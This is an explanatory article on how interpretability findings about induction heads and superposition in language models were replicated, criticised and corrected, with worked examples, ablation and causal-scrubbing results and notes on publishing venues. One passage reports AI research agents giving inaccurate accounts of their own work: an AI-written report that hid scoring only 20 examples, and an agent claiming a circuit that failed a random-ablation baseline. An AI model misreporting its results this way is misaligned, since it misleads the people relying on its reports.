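# How interpretability claims spread and get corrected: replication and commentary on induction heads, superposition and sparse autoencoders

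## The field, its publishing habits and what counts as a replication

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out the internal computations a neural network uses to produce its outputs. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training data, but an automatic training process sets the millions or billions of numbers it computes with, and nobody writes down what those numbers mean. Researchers in the field usually compare their work to reverse engineering, in which someone recovers readable source code from a finished program.

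Between 2021 and 2023, three ideas became central to much of this work on language models. Induction heads are components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it that time. Superposition occurs when a network represents more concepts in a layer than the layer has dimensions. Sparse autoencoders are small auxiliary networks meant to separate those concepts. All three ideas spread through web articles, forum posts and shared code, often before peer review and sometimes without it, so it is important to know who tried to repeat the findings and exactly what they repeated.

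### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models use the transformer architecture. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. After "The cat sat on the", a decent model gives "mat" a high probability and "of" a very low one.

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use in experiments). These numbers, and all the others the model computes while it processes a text, are its activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Each token's vector then passes through a series of layers, each of which computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The running total is called the residual stream.

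Each layer has two parts, attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each token, a head divides a fixed total of attention among that token and the ones before it, then copies in a blend of their information, weighted by the attention. Some heads put almost all their attention on the immediately preceding token. The MLP layer processes each token's vector separately, running it through simple units called neurons and adding the result back to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, which for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

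Researchers often study what a component of a model does by ablation, which means removing or replacing the component's output to see what the model loses. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) set the output of one attention head at a time to zero and compared the resulting model with the intact one, a procedure they liken loosely to knocking out a gene. They did this more than 50,000 times, but only in small models because of the computation required. Two papers that both report ablating a head may have used different methods. Deleting a head outright also changes where later heads attend, so Olsson and colleagues mostly used a version that kept the later heads' attention fixed and removed only the content the ablated head had passed on.

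A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labeled examples to read a property from a model's activations. For example, a probe could be trained on activations from a thousand sentences, half English and half French, to compute a weighted sum that is positive for French. If the probe then sorts new sentences correctly, the activations contain information about the text's language, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. Probes take little compute, so they often serve as a baseline, a simpler method that a new method must beat to be worth the extra compute.

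### Where the work appears

The field's long, illustrated web articles owe a lot to Distill, an online machine learning journal that operated from 2016 to 2021. Under Distill's rules, an editor first assessed each submission in one to four weeks, and outside reviewers then took another one to three months. The journal made the reviews of every published article public. After publication, readers could file objections, and the journal could print a serious one in the article's margin if the author ignored it.

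In August 2019 Distill published a "discussion article" about another group's paper. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues had argued that adversarial examples, images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier get them wrong, work because they contain real patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see. As evidence, they showed that a network trained on such altered images did well on ordinary ones. The editors invited outside researchers to comment and printed six comments with the original authors' replies in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). Two commenters who had been sceptical, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, each rewrote the central experiment from scratch and got it to work, and no attempt to repeat any of the experiments failed.

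The comments also did more than repeat the original experiments. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested a more mundane explanation, that faint traces of ordinary visible cues had leaked into the altered images. Leakage could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in one version of the experiment, but Goh found no sign of it in the other. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples such that a network trained on them learned nothing about real images, so at least some adversarial examples are just bugs.

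Machine learning results are rarely checked better than this, and the conditions here were favourable. The original authors had released their code, models and data, and the editors had sought out experts, some of whom were already working on the same results. Some commenters spent weeks on the work.

Distill stopped two years later. Its farewell statement (Distill, 2021) described burnt-out volunteers, who had put 50 hours or more into some early articles, and editors who no longer believed in the journal model. The editors doubted that journal-led review catches many errors. They thought most papers would do better self-published, with reviewers' effort saved for the controversial and important ones, and they cited the discussion article as evidence that people work much harder on a review that matters. Chris Olah, who had organised the discussion with Ludwig Schubert, helped draft the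 statement. He was also the corresponding author of the induction heads paper.

That paper came out on the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a website where Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, publishes its interpretability research. Anthropic published the first articles in December 2021, and writes there that the team would previously have submitted its work to Distill. No journal reviews the articles before publication, so the authors arrange any checking themselves. For the induction heads paper, they corresponded with outside researchers and, following Distill's experiment, published invited comments at the end, including two replications.

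Corrections on the Thread appear as a change log at the foot of an article or a notice above the affected passage. The site also carries short, informal updates. In the February issue of *Circuits Updates* (2024), Anthropic asks readers to treat the contents like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Two of the items now open with a note that the team's views have changed and a reference to the March update.

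LessWrong is an open web forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. In 2018 its team launched the Alignment Forum, a more selective site that runs on the same database. According to the Alignment Forum's FAQ *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, whose text dates from 2021, some 50 to 100 members could post without review. Anyone else's post goes into a queue. The Alignment Forum promises a decision within three days and at least one sentence of explanation for a rejection. The author can keep editing the post, and it goes live on LessWrong immediately either way, so the review affects only how prominent it is.

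The Alignment Forum's FAQ describes voting by readers as "peer review", but a vote only records approval, and voters don't have to run any experiments. Any real checking happens in the comments. A LessWrong post, *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, objected that the membership process was not public. The people who set up the forum defended restricted membership on the grounds that almost none of the researchers they consulted would have joined an open forum. Industrial teams also use the forum. Google DeepMind's interpretability group has posted replications and negative results there that fell below its bar for a paper, stating its confidence in them where possible and warning that some would turn out wrong.

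Most machine learning papers appear on arXiv, a public archive, usually before a conference has accepted them. Moderators check that a submission looks like scholarship and is in the right category. The archive's guide for *Volunteer moderators* describes a typical day as ten papers in about ten minutes and makes clear that moderators are not referees.

An author who finds a mistake posts a new version, and under the rules in *To replace an article* the old versions stay public, so readers can compare them. An outsider who finds one can submit a formal Comment, and the authors may Reply. *Policies for specific content types* allows each critic one Comment per paper, which the critic can revise for any further rounds. The growing number of submissions is straining even this light screening. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that monthly submissions rose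 from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, partly because of AI tools, and since 1 October the archive has limited each author to two new papers a month. The Decoder reported that it also now expects computer science review articles and position papers to have passed peer review elsewhere first.

Work published elsewhere mostly appears at the big conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where outside referees must approve each paper. The referees either volunteer or are required to serve, and they have several weeks to do the job. NeurIPS alone had more than 21,000 submissions in 2025, by the lower of two published counts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the conferences have no editorial board able to remove a flawed paper, no procedure for attaching an erratum and no power to make authors withdraw. ICLR accepts public comments, but few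 people read them. Comments struggled for readers even in Distill's much-praised format. By Schaeffer and colleagues' count, Nakkiran's comment there has 2% of the citations of the paper it answered. They want a dedicated conference track for refutations. They are not neutral, since several of their examples are disputes they took part in, and they admit to relying partly on anecdote, but the gaps in procedure are real.

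### Five ways to check a result

Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that mature sciences work within paradigms, which are shared sets of concepts, model problems and methods that researchers use to decide what to work on and what counts as a result. Trott (2025) calls the mechanistic study of language models arguably "pre-paradigmatic" in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. Two people can therefore accept every number in a paper and still disagree about whether the results show anything. "It replicated" can mean at least five things, and an invented claim helps to distinguish them.

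Suppose a team reports that one attention head in a small language model is a "quote-closer". Whenever a quotation is open, the head puts 80% of its attention on the opening quotation mark, so the team concludes that this head makes the model close its quotations.

The simplest check is reproduction, which means downloading the team's code and model, running them, and seeing whether 80% comes out again. This is often harder than it sounds. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent to try to reproduce 30 pieces of interpretability research, and more than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because AI agents had produced 20 of the 30 pieces, a piece counted as failing if it failed a single checklist item, an item counted as failed if it failed in any of three runs, and many failures were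 things like missing packages.

In one of the more serious cases, an AI-written report gave a correlation of 0.66 where the rerun gave 0.72, because its code had scored only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention. Human experts using the same checklist missed this. They needed an average of 2.2 hours per piece, which partly explains why conference referees rarely attempt such checks.

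Rerunning the code also reproduces its bugs, so a second researcher might instead read only the team's description, write new code, gather new texts full of quotations, and measure the head's attention independently. This is replication in the strict sense, and Goh and Nakkiran did it for Distill. The test of *Mechanist*, an AI research system from August 2026, takes the idea to an extreme. Its developers picked 16 recent interpretability papers and gave the system only the claim from each, without the paper or code, so it had to design the experiment too. The scores in *Mechanist* (2026) measure how soundly the AI systems did this work, not whether the 16 claims are true.

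The quote-closer might still be a quirk of one model. A third researcher looks for it in five models from other companies and finds a head that behaves the same way in each. This also counts as replication, but it raises the question of what makes two heads "the same", since a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. Trott suggests that heads could match in what they do, when they appear in training, how deep in the network they sit, which other heads they interact with, or where they lie in the geometry of the weights.

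To test this, Trott tracked a very simple kind of head, one that attends to the preceding token, in four sizes of the Pythia model family, with nine training runs of each size that differed only in their random starting point. Strong previous-token attention appeared at around 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens, in all four sizes. The location of these heads varied a good deal more than the timing. A claim about a head can therefore carry over to new models in some respects but not others. Trott also notes that an attention pattern is necessary but not sufficient for establishing what a head does.

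Testing whether the quote-closer closes quotes requires intervening on the head, by ablating it and counting how often the model still produces the closing mark. If the rate hardly changes, the head was tracking quotation marks and something else was closing them. Ablating a few random heads provides a baseline, because damaging any part of a network does some harm. Bai and colleagues found a claim that failed this comparison. An AI agent had reported finding the circuit a model uses to handle unanswerable questions, but removing that circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. Ablation can also make an important head look unimportant, because a network may have spare heads that take over when the main one is removed.

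Finally, someone proposes using the quote-closer as a tool for flagging unclosed quotations in people's drafts. The right comparison is a ten-line script that counts quotation marks. If the script does better, the tool is pointless, even though the discovery may be true. The baseline must also be fair. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a new training algorithm that appeared to beat the standard one until another researcher noticed that its developers had tuned the standard one badly. The researcher said so only on Twitter, believing nobody would value a paper about it.

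The quote-closer could pass the rerun, the rewrite and the search in five other models, then fail both the ablation and the comparison with the script. The first three checks all measure the same quantity again, the share of attention on the opening mark. Quotation marks are conspicuous, so it would not be surprising if every language model had a head that attends to them. But the team's claim was about what makes the model close a quotation, and the attention figure is only indirect evidence for that. Measuring it in a hundred more models would make the figure more certain but add little support for the claim.

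## Induction heads and the replications printed with them, 2021 to 2022

In December 2021, Anthropic researchers described induction heads, which are attention heads in transformers that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. In March 2022, they made a much larger claim, that these heads may be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large models, meaning most of the improvement a model gets from the material in its prompt. The two replications that Anthropic printed with the March paper, and a more demanding study in December 2022, tested the claim about copying but not the larger claim, which would matter far more if true.

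### How the circuit works

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyzed attention-only transformers (those without MLP layers) of at most two layers. For each token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value, which are all vectors. The head's attention from token i to token j is softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ), where softmax turns a set of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The better the current token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more attention that earlier token gets. The head then copies information from the earlier tokens' values to the current token. Different weights control where a head attends and what it copies, so researchers can study the two separately.

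The opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book is a good example because it repeats the name "Dursley", which a typical tokenizer splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". Suppose the model has read "Mr Dursley" near the start and has now reached "Mrs Durs".

1. In the first layer, at the position of the original "ley", a previous-token head attends one step back to "urs" and adds information about it to the vector for "ley". That vector now records both that this token is "ley" and that the token before it was "urs".
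2. In the second layer, at the new "urs", the induction head computes its query from "urs". It computes its keys from what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at the old "ley" effectively stands for "comes after urs". The query and key match, and most of the attention goes to "ley".
3. The induction head copies the identity of "ley" to the current position and raises its logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. The model predicts "ley".

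If "urs" has not appeared before, the head attends to the first token of the text and contributes almost nothing.

A one-layer model can't do this. A head's score for a pair of tokens depends only on those two tokens, and without an earlier layer, the vector for "ley" has no information about the tokens before it. One-layer models copy more crudely, by attending to any earlier token that could plausibly come next according to general statistics. An induction head doesn't need those statistics, so it should also work on nonsense. Elhage and colleagues tested this on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence.

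They also checked the weights directly. If a matrix M maps a combination of tokens v to a positive multiple of itself (Mv = λv, with λ above zero), those tokens raise their own scores, which is roughly what copying means. A random matrix has about as many negative values of λ as positive ones. An induction head should have mostly positive values in both the matrix that matches queries to keys and the matrix that copies, and every induction head in the model did. The team had picked these heads for how strongly they combined with an earlier head, and a strong combination need not be positive, so the result isn't circular.

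### A definition based on behaviour

Reading a circuit from the weights is practical in a two-layer model, but MLP layers make it much harder. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that immediately followed an earlier copy of the current token (prefix matching) and raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The randomness matters because in ordinary prose a head could attend to the right word only because that word was a likely continuation.

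The team measured each head's prefix-matching score on ten sequences. For each one, they drew 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common, repeated them four times and put a start token in front. The score is the average share of attention that goes to the positions an induction head should attend to. The copying score runs from −1 to 1. Heads fall along a continuum on both scores, so classifying them requires choosing a cut-off, although the paper reports a clear group of heads far above chance.

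A correction in September 2022 introduced an error into the published description of this test, which could mislead anyone reimplementing the test from it. The team changed the definition of prefix matching from attending to tokens "preceded by the current token" to attending to tokens "followed by" it. The old wording was right, because in the sequence A B … A, the head attends from the second A to B, which comes after the first A. Read literally, the new wording describes attending to whatever token came before the first A. The paper's next sentence makes the intended meaning clear, and nothing suggests that the team's own code had the mistake.

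The behavioural definition also doesn't specify the circuit, so two heads can meet it while working differently. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that GPT-2 does induction partly in another way, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position.

### What the paper measured

The phrase "in-context learning" refers to at least two measurements. Most people mean few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model answers correctly after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt, such as four English words with their French translations. Olsson and colleagues used the token-loss difference, which is the average loss on the 50th token of a text minus the average loss on the 500th. They preferred it because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of tasks, though they conceded that it doesn't isolate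 any particular behaviour.

Loss here is measured in nats, the unit that results from using the natural logarithm. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

The team studied 34 models and trained each one once. Most were small, with one to six layers, and some of these had no MLP layers. Six were full-scale models, with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The team saved 200 snapshots of each small model during training, but only 14 or 15 of each full-scale one.

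In the models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in a narrow window early in training and stayed there. The main text places this "phase change" at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, though the technical details give 1 to 3 billion for the small models. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss had a visible bump. One-layer models had no induction heads and no bump, and their predictions improved little later in the text.

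Individual predictions changed as one would expect. On the Harry Potter passage, the model got much better at completing "The Dursleys" once the name had appeared. It got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The final token-loss difference of 0.4 nats was nearly the same for a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model. Olsson and colleagues called this strange and checked that it didn't depend on their choice of positions 50 and 500. Large models predict better everywhere, but they gain their whole advantage early in the text, most of it within the first ten tokens, and then improve by about the same amount as small ones. The later gains may be harder to achieve for large models, since they start from a lower loss. Even so, a measure that is nearly the same for such different models must be missing much of what large models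 do with their prompts. Evidence that induction heads drive the token-loss difference is therefore not automatically evidence that they drive few-shot accuracy.

### Six arguments for the majority claim

The timing is the broadest evidence, since it covers models of every size. More than 75% of the final token-loss difference appeared in the same window as the induction heads, and two sharp changes are unlikely to coincide by chance across so many models. But both could have a common cause. Perhaps the phase change is when a model learns to combine heads from different layers, which would make induction heads possible along with several other mechanisms. The timing is also weaker evidence in the full-scale models, which have only about 15 points in time to compare. And the token-loss difference could stay flat after the phase change while the mechanisms behind it changed.

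To get beyond correlation, the team changed the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each token's key became a mixture of its own key and the previous token's, s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁, where s is a learned value between 0 and 1. This gives the model the shifted key that normally requires a previous-token head, so even one layer should be able to do induction. The one-layer model went through the phase change, and the two-layer model went through it earlier than usual. The experiment shows that induction is enough to produce the phase change in a tiny model. The team rated it as weak evidence for large models, which have room for other mechanisms too.

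The ablations are the strongest part of the paper. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the token-loss difference. Removing most other heads increased it, because the model becomes worse at ordinary prediction without them and copying can help more. The effect was similar in small models with MLP layers but harder to interpret, because MLP layers can combine the outputs of several heads, so the effects of removing heads one at a time no longer simply add up.

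The team ran no ablations on the full-scale models because of the computation required. It estimated that the computation needed for a complete set grows as the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so the largest model would have needed about 10,000 times as much as the smallest full-scale one. Ablating a few selected heads would have taken far less computation, but the paper reports no such ablations for the full-scale models either.

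For large models, Olsson and colleagues gave examples of heads that did more than literal copying. They proposed that induction heads can complete a pattern with something similar to what came before, so that A\* B\* … A leads to B, where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B. When the same sentence appeared in English, French and German, one head in the 13-billion-parameter model attended to the corresponding words. Another head handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple snake: 2", where the number depended on whether the line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type.

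Both heads also met the definition on random tokens, although the translation head's copying score was only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for a head that copied literally. The examples, which the team picked out as anecdotes, show that some induction heads are versatile, but not how much of a large model's in-context learning such heads perform.

The remaining two arguments are inferences from the earlier ones. The first is that the known mechanism would naturally extend to abstract matching if a head compared meanings instead of exact tokens. The second is that every measurement looked alike in small and large models, so the simplest explanation is that the same mechanism operates in both. Olsson and colleagues themselves noted, however, that larger models have more heads, and that above some size other kinds of cooperating heads could together contribute more than the induction heads do.

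Some results remained unexplained even in the small models. In one six-layer attention-only model, removing a head that was not an induction head had an effect similar to undoing the phase change. In a six-layer model with MLP layers, removing one induction head shifted the token-loss difference in the opposite direction from removing the others.

The paper summarises its own evidence in a table, which separates contributing something to in-context learning from contributing most of it:

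| | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute the majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The "medium" rating for the majority claim, in the bottom-right cell, seems generous. With no ablations and a weak architectural experiment, the claim rests mainly on the coincidence in timing and the resemblance to smaller models. The team was open about this, calling the evidence "preliminary and indirect" in the abstract and explaining in the introduction that they wanted to establish a norm of reporting such evidence even when it isn't conclusive.

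### The two invited replications

Adam Scherlis worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had been studying its own two-layer attention-only transformers. Induction heads reliably appeared in them, often one per model, with a previous-token head in the layer below.

Scherlis's team tested the explanation by replacing a head's attention with an idealised version. If a previous-token head only attends one step back, forcing it to attend exactly one step back should not raise the loss. They compared the loss after this replacement with the loss after removing the head entirely. As a hypothetical example, if removing a head raises the loss by 0.100 and idealising its attention raises it by 0.035, the idealised version has recovered 65% of the difference.

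The idealised version of the previous-token head recovered 99%. For the induction head, a simple rule recovered about 65%. Under this rule, the head attends to the token that followed an exact earlier match, or to the first token if there is no match. Letting the rule also match two tokens in a row, so that A B C … A B leads to C, recovered another 10%. About a quarter of what the induction head's attention contributed was still unexplained, even though the model was one of the simplest transformers that can do induction.

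This is a replication in the strict sense, with separately trained models and a different test, and it supports the copying claim well. But it covers the kind of model where Anthropic's evidence was already strongest. Scherlis also measured what each head contributed to the loss, not how much of the model's in-context learning came from induction heads.

Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, applied the behavioural definition to public models trained by other organisations. Lieberum found "potential induction heads" in GPT-2 and in GPT-Neo, an open model family from the research group EleutherAI, mostly from the middle layers onwards. They included head 20 in layer 21 of the largest GPT-2 and head 0 in layer 12 of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. When the Harry Potter paragraph appeared twice in a prompt, almost every token in the repeat attended to the token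 that had followed its first occurrence.

Lieberum's comment extends the copying claim to larger models with MLP layers, trained by other developers on different data. This matters because every model in the paper came from Anthropic. However, the comment covers only what a head attends to and which logits it raises. Lieberum reported no ablations, so the comment doesn't establish how much GPT-2 depends on these heads. It also couldn't confirm the two-step circuit, because GPT-2 seems to do induction partly through another mechanism.

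Lieberum disagreed with the paper on a side issue. The paper had speculated about the shortest context in which induction heads could form. Lieberum had seen models learn induction easily from four-token texts, and thought the minimum depended more on the data than on the model.

Both invited commenters were already working on induction heads, so they were well qualified but not a random sample of the field. Their comments were published with the article, so the copying claim had outside support from the start. A reader who saw two boxes headed "Replication" at the end of a paper about in-context learning could easily have assumed, wrongly, that they covered its main thesis.

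Within weeks, the press reported the larger claim to a wider public. In April, Quanta Magazine (2022) wrote that the findings from small models "carry over" to full-scale ones, where induction heads "appear to strongly contribute" to some remarkable behaviours. The word "appear" keeps some of the original caution, but the passage doesn't distinguish the causal evidence in small models from the correlational evidence in large ones. It also lists arithmetic among the behaviours. Olsson and colleagues had shown heads that copied, translated and sorted lines into categories, but none that did arithmetic.

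### Redwood's causal scrubbing study

Causal scrubbing, a method that Redwood Research published in December 2022, tests whether an explanation of a component leaves anything out, whereas ablation tests whether the component matters. Any explanation of a circuit implies that some of the model's activations are irrelevant. Researchers replace all of these with activations from an unrelated text. If the explanation is right, the model should predict about as well as before.

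The Redwood team applied this to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads in each layer. They identified two induction heads and a previous-token head from attention patterns, then measured the loss only after tokens for which induction usually helps. The intact model had a loss of 0.160. Feeding the two induction heads a different text, while the rest of the model received the correct one, raised the loss to 0.213. The score for an explanation of the heads is the percentage of this 0.053 gap that it restores.

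The standard explanation of the circuit has three assumptions. The induction head's query depends only on the current token, its key depends only on what the previous-token head wrote about the preceding token, and its value depends only on the token it attends to. Imposing each assumption separately closed 51%, 79% and 90% of the gap in loss between the broken and intact models. Imposing all three at once closed only 35%, leaving the loss at about 0.194.

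The team then relaxed the story step by step:

| Explanation of the induction heads | Gap restored |
|---|---|
| Standard story, all three assumptions together | 35% |
| Also includes the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 62% |
| Also lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 76% |
| Also corrects for three first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token | 86% |
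| Also allows for contexts where the previous-token head behaves unusually | 89% |

Some of these additions are easy to understand. At "Mrs Durs", both "D" and "urs" match the earlier name, and matching both is better evidence than matching "urs" alone. The final step accounts for quirks such as the previous-token head often skipping "a" and "an". A version that left the previous-token head and the three token-matching heads unrestricted reached 91%, but the team wanted a more specific explanation, since one that permits everything would always score perfectly.

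The contrast with Scherlis's 99% is smaller than it looks. Scherlis idealised one head's attention and left the rest of the model unchanged, which showed that the previous-token head attends to the previous token. Causal scrubbing tested whether the induction heads use anything besides that head's output, and they do. The percentages also depend on the set-up. The team's explanations restored less of the loss when they measured it on all tokens instead of the selected ones.

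The Redwood team called their starting hypothesis "quite incorrect", but when they described the experiment to some of the induction heads paper's authors and asked them to guess the score, the guesses were roughly right. The original authors evidently regarded the two-step circuit as a simplification, and both Anthropic papers mention heads that match on several tokens. Causal scrubbing measured how much the simplification leaves out. The copying claim held up, since the heads still did induction and mattered to the loss, but the usual explanation of how they do it accounted for about one-third of their behavior in this model.

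Anthropic found something similar in its own work through a software bug. To measure how strongly pairs of heads combined, its researchers needed the Frobenius norm, a measure of size, of a product of matrices. Their code rearranged the product to save time, which is valid for some quantities, such as the trace, where Tr(AB) = Tr(BA), but not for the Frobenius norm. The faulty formula happened to respond strongly to the link between previous-token heads and induction heads and to filter out most other links.

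In the original diagram of the two-layer model, the induction heads drew on a single first-layer head. In the corrected diagram, two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Elhage and colleagues placed a notice above the faulty diagram, then printed both versions and explained the error at the end of the article. The previous-token head's role didn't change, but the example they had chosen for its simplicity was more complicated than they had thought.

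In February 2023, Olah added a summary of follow-up work to the same article, writing that a number of researchers had "reproduced the general results about induction heads". That was true of the copying claim, but testing the majority claim still required removing the induction heads from large models and measuring the effect on in-context learning, preferably by few-shot accuracy as well as token-loss difference. Such work came later, with the discovery of function vector heads and experiments on models trained without copying.

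## Superposition: a toy model that was easy to repeat, from 2022

Many neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. A neuron might fire on Korean text, legal citations and the word "seven", so researchers can't tell from its firing alone which of the three the model has just read. Such neurons, called polysemantic, make it very hard to reverse engineer a network one neuron at a time.

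In September 2022, six months after the induction heads paper, Anthropic published a possible explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Elhage, Hume and colleagues built networks small enough to understand completely and showed that these networks can represent more features than they have dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in Korean". The team assumed that a network represents each feature as a direction in its activations, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis.

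A space with 100 dimensions has room for only 100 directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Using these extra directions lets a network represent more features but causes interference, because each active feature looks slightly like several others. If most features are absent most of the time, they rarely interfere, and the benefit of representing more of them can outweigh the interference. Neurons then become polysemantic because there are more features than neurons.

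Other groups repeated the main experiments within weeks, some before the article was published. They showed that the toy networks behave as described, but not that large language models do the same, which is much harder to test.

The first version of the article traced the idea of superposition to earlier work on polysemantic neurons. Readers then pointed out related work that the team had missed, and the current version credits Arora and colleagues, who had suggested that the vector for a word with several meanings is a superposition of one vector per meaning.

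### The toy model

The network squeezes a list of n features, x, into m dimensions and then tries to recover the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction for feature i, and b is a list of adjustable constants called biases. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

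L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Because the researchers invent the features, they know exactly what the network should contain, which nobody knows for a real language model.

With 20 features, five dimensions and no sparsity, the network stored each of the five most important features in its own dimension and left out the rest. As the features became sparser, the less important ones began to share dimensions in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and eventually all of them did. Without the ReLU, the network stored no more than five features at any sparsity.

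### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, with two features and one dimension, shows why sparsity matters. Here W is two numbers. One option is W = [1, 0], which stores the first feature perfectly and ignores the second. The network's best output for the second feature is then always its average value, which the bias supplies.

The other option is W = [1, −1], which stores the features in opposite directions. If the input is (0.8, 0), then h = 0.8. The outputs before the ReLU are 0.8 and −0.8, and the ReLU turns the second into zero, so the network recovers (0.8, 0) exactly. It also recovers (0, 0.5). But if both features are present, as in (0.8, 0.5), then h = 0.3 and the output is (0.3, 0), which is wrong by 0.5 on each feature.

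For two equally important features, each present with probability p = 1 − S, ignoring one gives an average loss of p/3 − p²/4. Sharing one dimension between them causes errors only when both are present, and gives an average loss of p²/3.

| Strategy | Both features always present | Each feature absent 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Store one, guess the average for the other | 0.083 | 0.031 |
| Store both in opposite directions | 0.333 | 0.003 |

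Sharing is four times worse when the features are always present and about nine times better when they are rare. With these fixed weights, the two strategies tie when each feature is absent about 43% of the time.

Whether two features share a dimension also depends on their relative importance. At 90% sparsity, the network does better by ignoring the second feature if it has less than about 6% of the first one's importance, and by giving it the whole dimension if it has more than about 17 times the first one's importance. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each combination of sparsity and importance, discarded the worst and averaged the others. The networks switched abruptly between ignoring the second feature, sharing the dimension and giving the second feature the whole dimension, so the team called this a phase change and drew a phase diagram of the three regions.

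In larger toy networks, with 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the features formed opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, depending on the sparsity. The team wrote that the geometry looked "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly a quirk of the toy model.

"Toy Models of Superposition" also tested whether a network can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. Computing an absolute value with ReLU neurons normally takes two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative, so 40 neurons would normally be enough for 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, a 40-neuron network computed approximate absolute values for more than 40 features.

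### Who repeated it

As with induction heads, Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment. The version that went on arXiv a week after publication has three comments, all of them replications. A note beneath them explains that the replicators wrote their own code from the description in an early draft. The other comments came later:

| Replicators | When printed | What they repeated |
|---|---|---|
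| Kshitij Sachan, Redwood Research | With the article | Basic results, phase diagrams, one plot of the geometry |
| Tom McGrath, DeepMind | With the article | Basic results, phase diagrams |
| Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing, OpenAI | With the article | Basic results, geometry, sudden jumps during training |
| Spencer Becker-Kahn, Future of Humanity Institute | Later | Some of the basic results, with smaller tests of geometry and training |
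| Adam Jermyn, Nicholas Schiefer and Evan Hubinger | Later | "Several" results, not listed |
| Marius Hobbhahn, University of Tübingen | Later | Basic results, and a version with ReLU neurons in the middle layer |

Becker-Kahn had also seen preliminary results before starting. Schiefer was an author of the original article, so that replication was not fully independent. The note about clean code was written when there were only three comments, so it doesn't show how the later replicators worked. However, Becker-Kahn and Jermyn's group both describe their replications as independent.

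All six agreed with the original. The OpenAI pair found the results "surprisingly easy to replicate", which makes sense because the experiments need only a few lines of code and synthetic data. Most machine learning papers have a much worse replication record, and the agreement rules out a bug in Anthropic's code as the explanation for the results.

McGrath's comment also corrected the theory. For two features in one dimension, without biases, McGrath calculated the expected loss exactly for every choice of W instead of comparing a few likely ones. This revealed an arrangement that the original team had not considered. Both weights are about 0.71, so the two features point the same way and the network can output only their average. This arrangement works best when both features are important and usually present. If they are always present, the loss is 0.083, compared with 0.333 when they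 point in opposite directions.

The original authors replied that they hadn't realised this could happen with uncorrelated features. The biases matter here because a network with them can also get 0.083 by ignoring one feature. McGrath's solution also explained a blurry patch in the original phase diagram, where the best weights change gradually instead of jumping.

Redwood's comment reported that the phase diagrams looked quite different with other activation functions, meaning other choices for the nonlinear step that ReLU performs. The group followed this up a month later with a toy model of its own. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, asked how a network should divide a limited number of dimensions among its features. They measured the fraction of a dimension that feature i receives, its capacity, as

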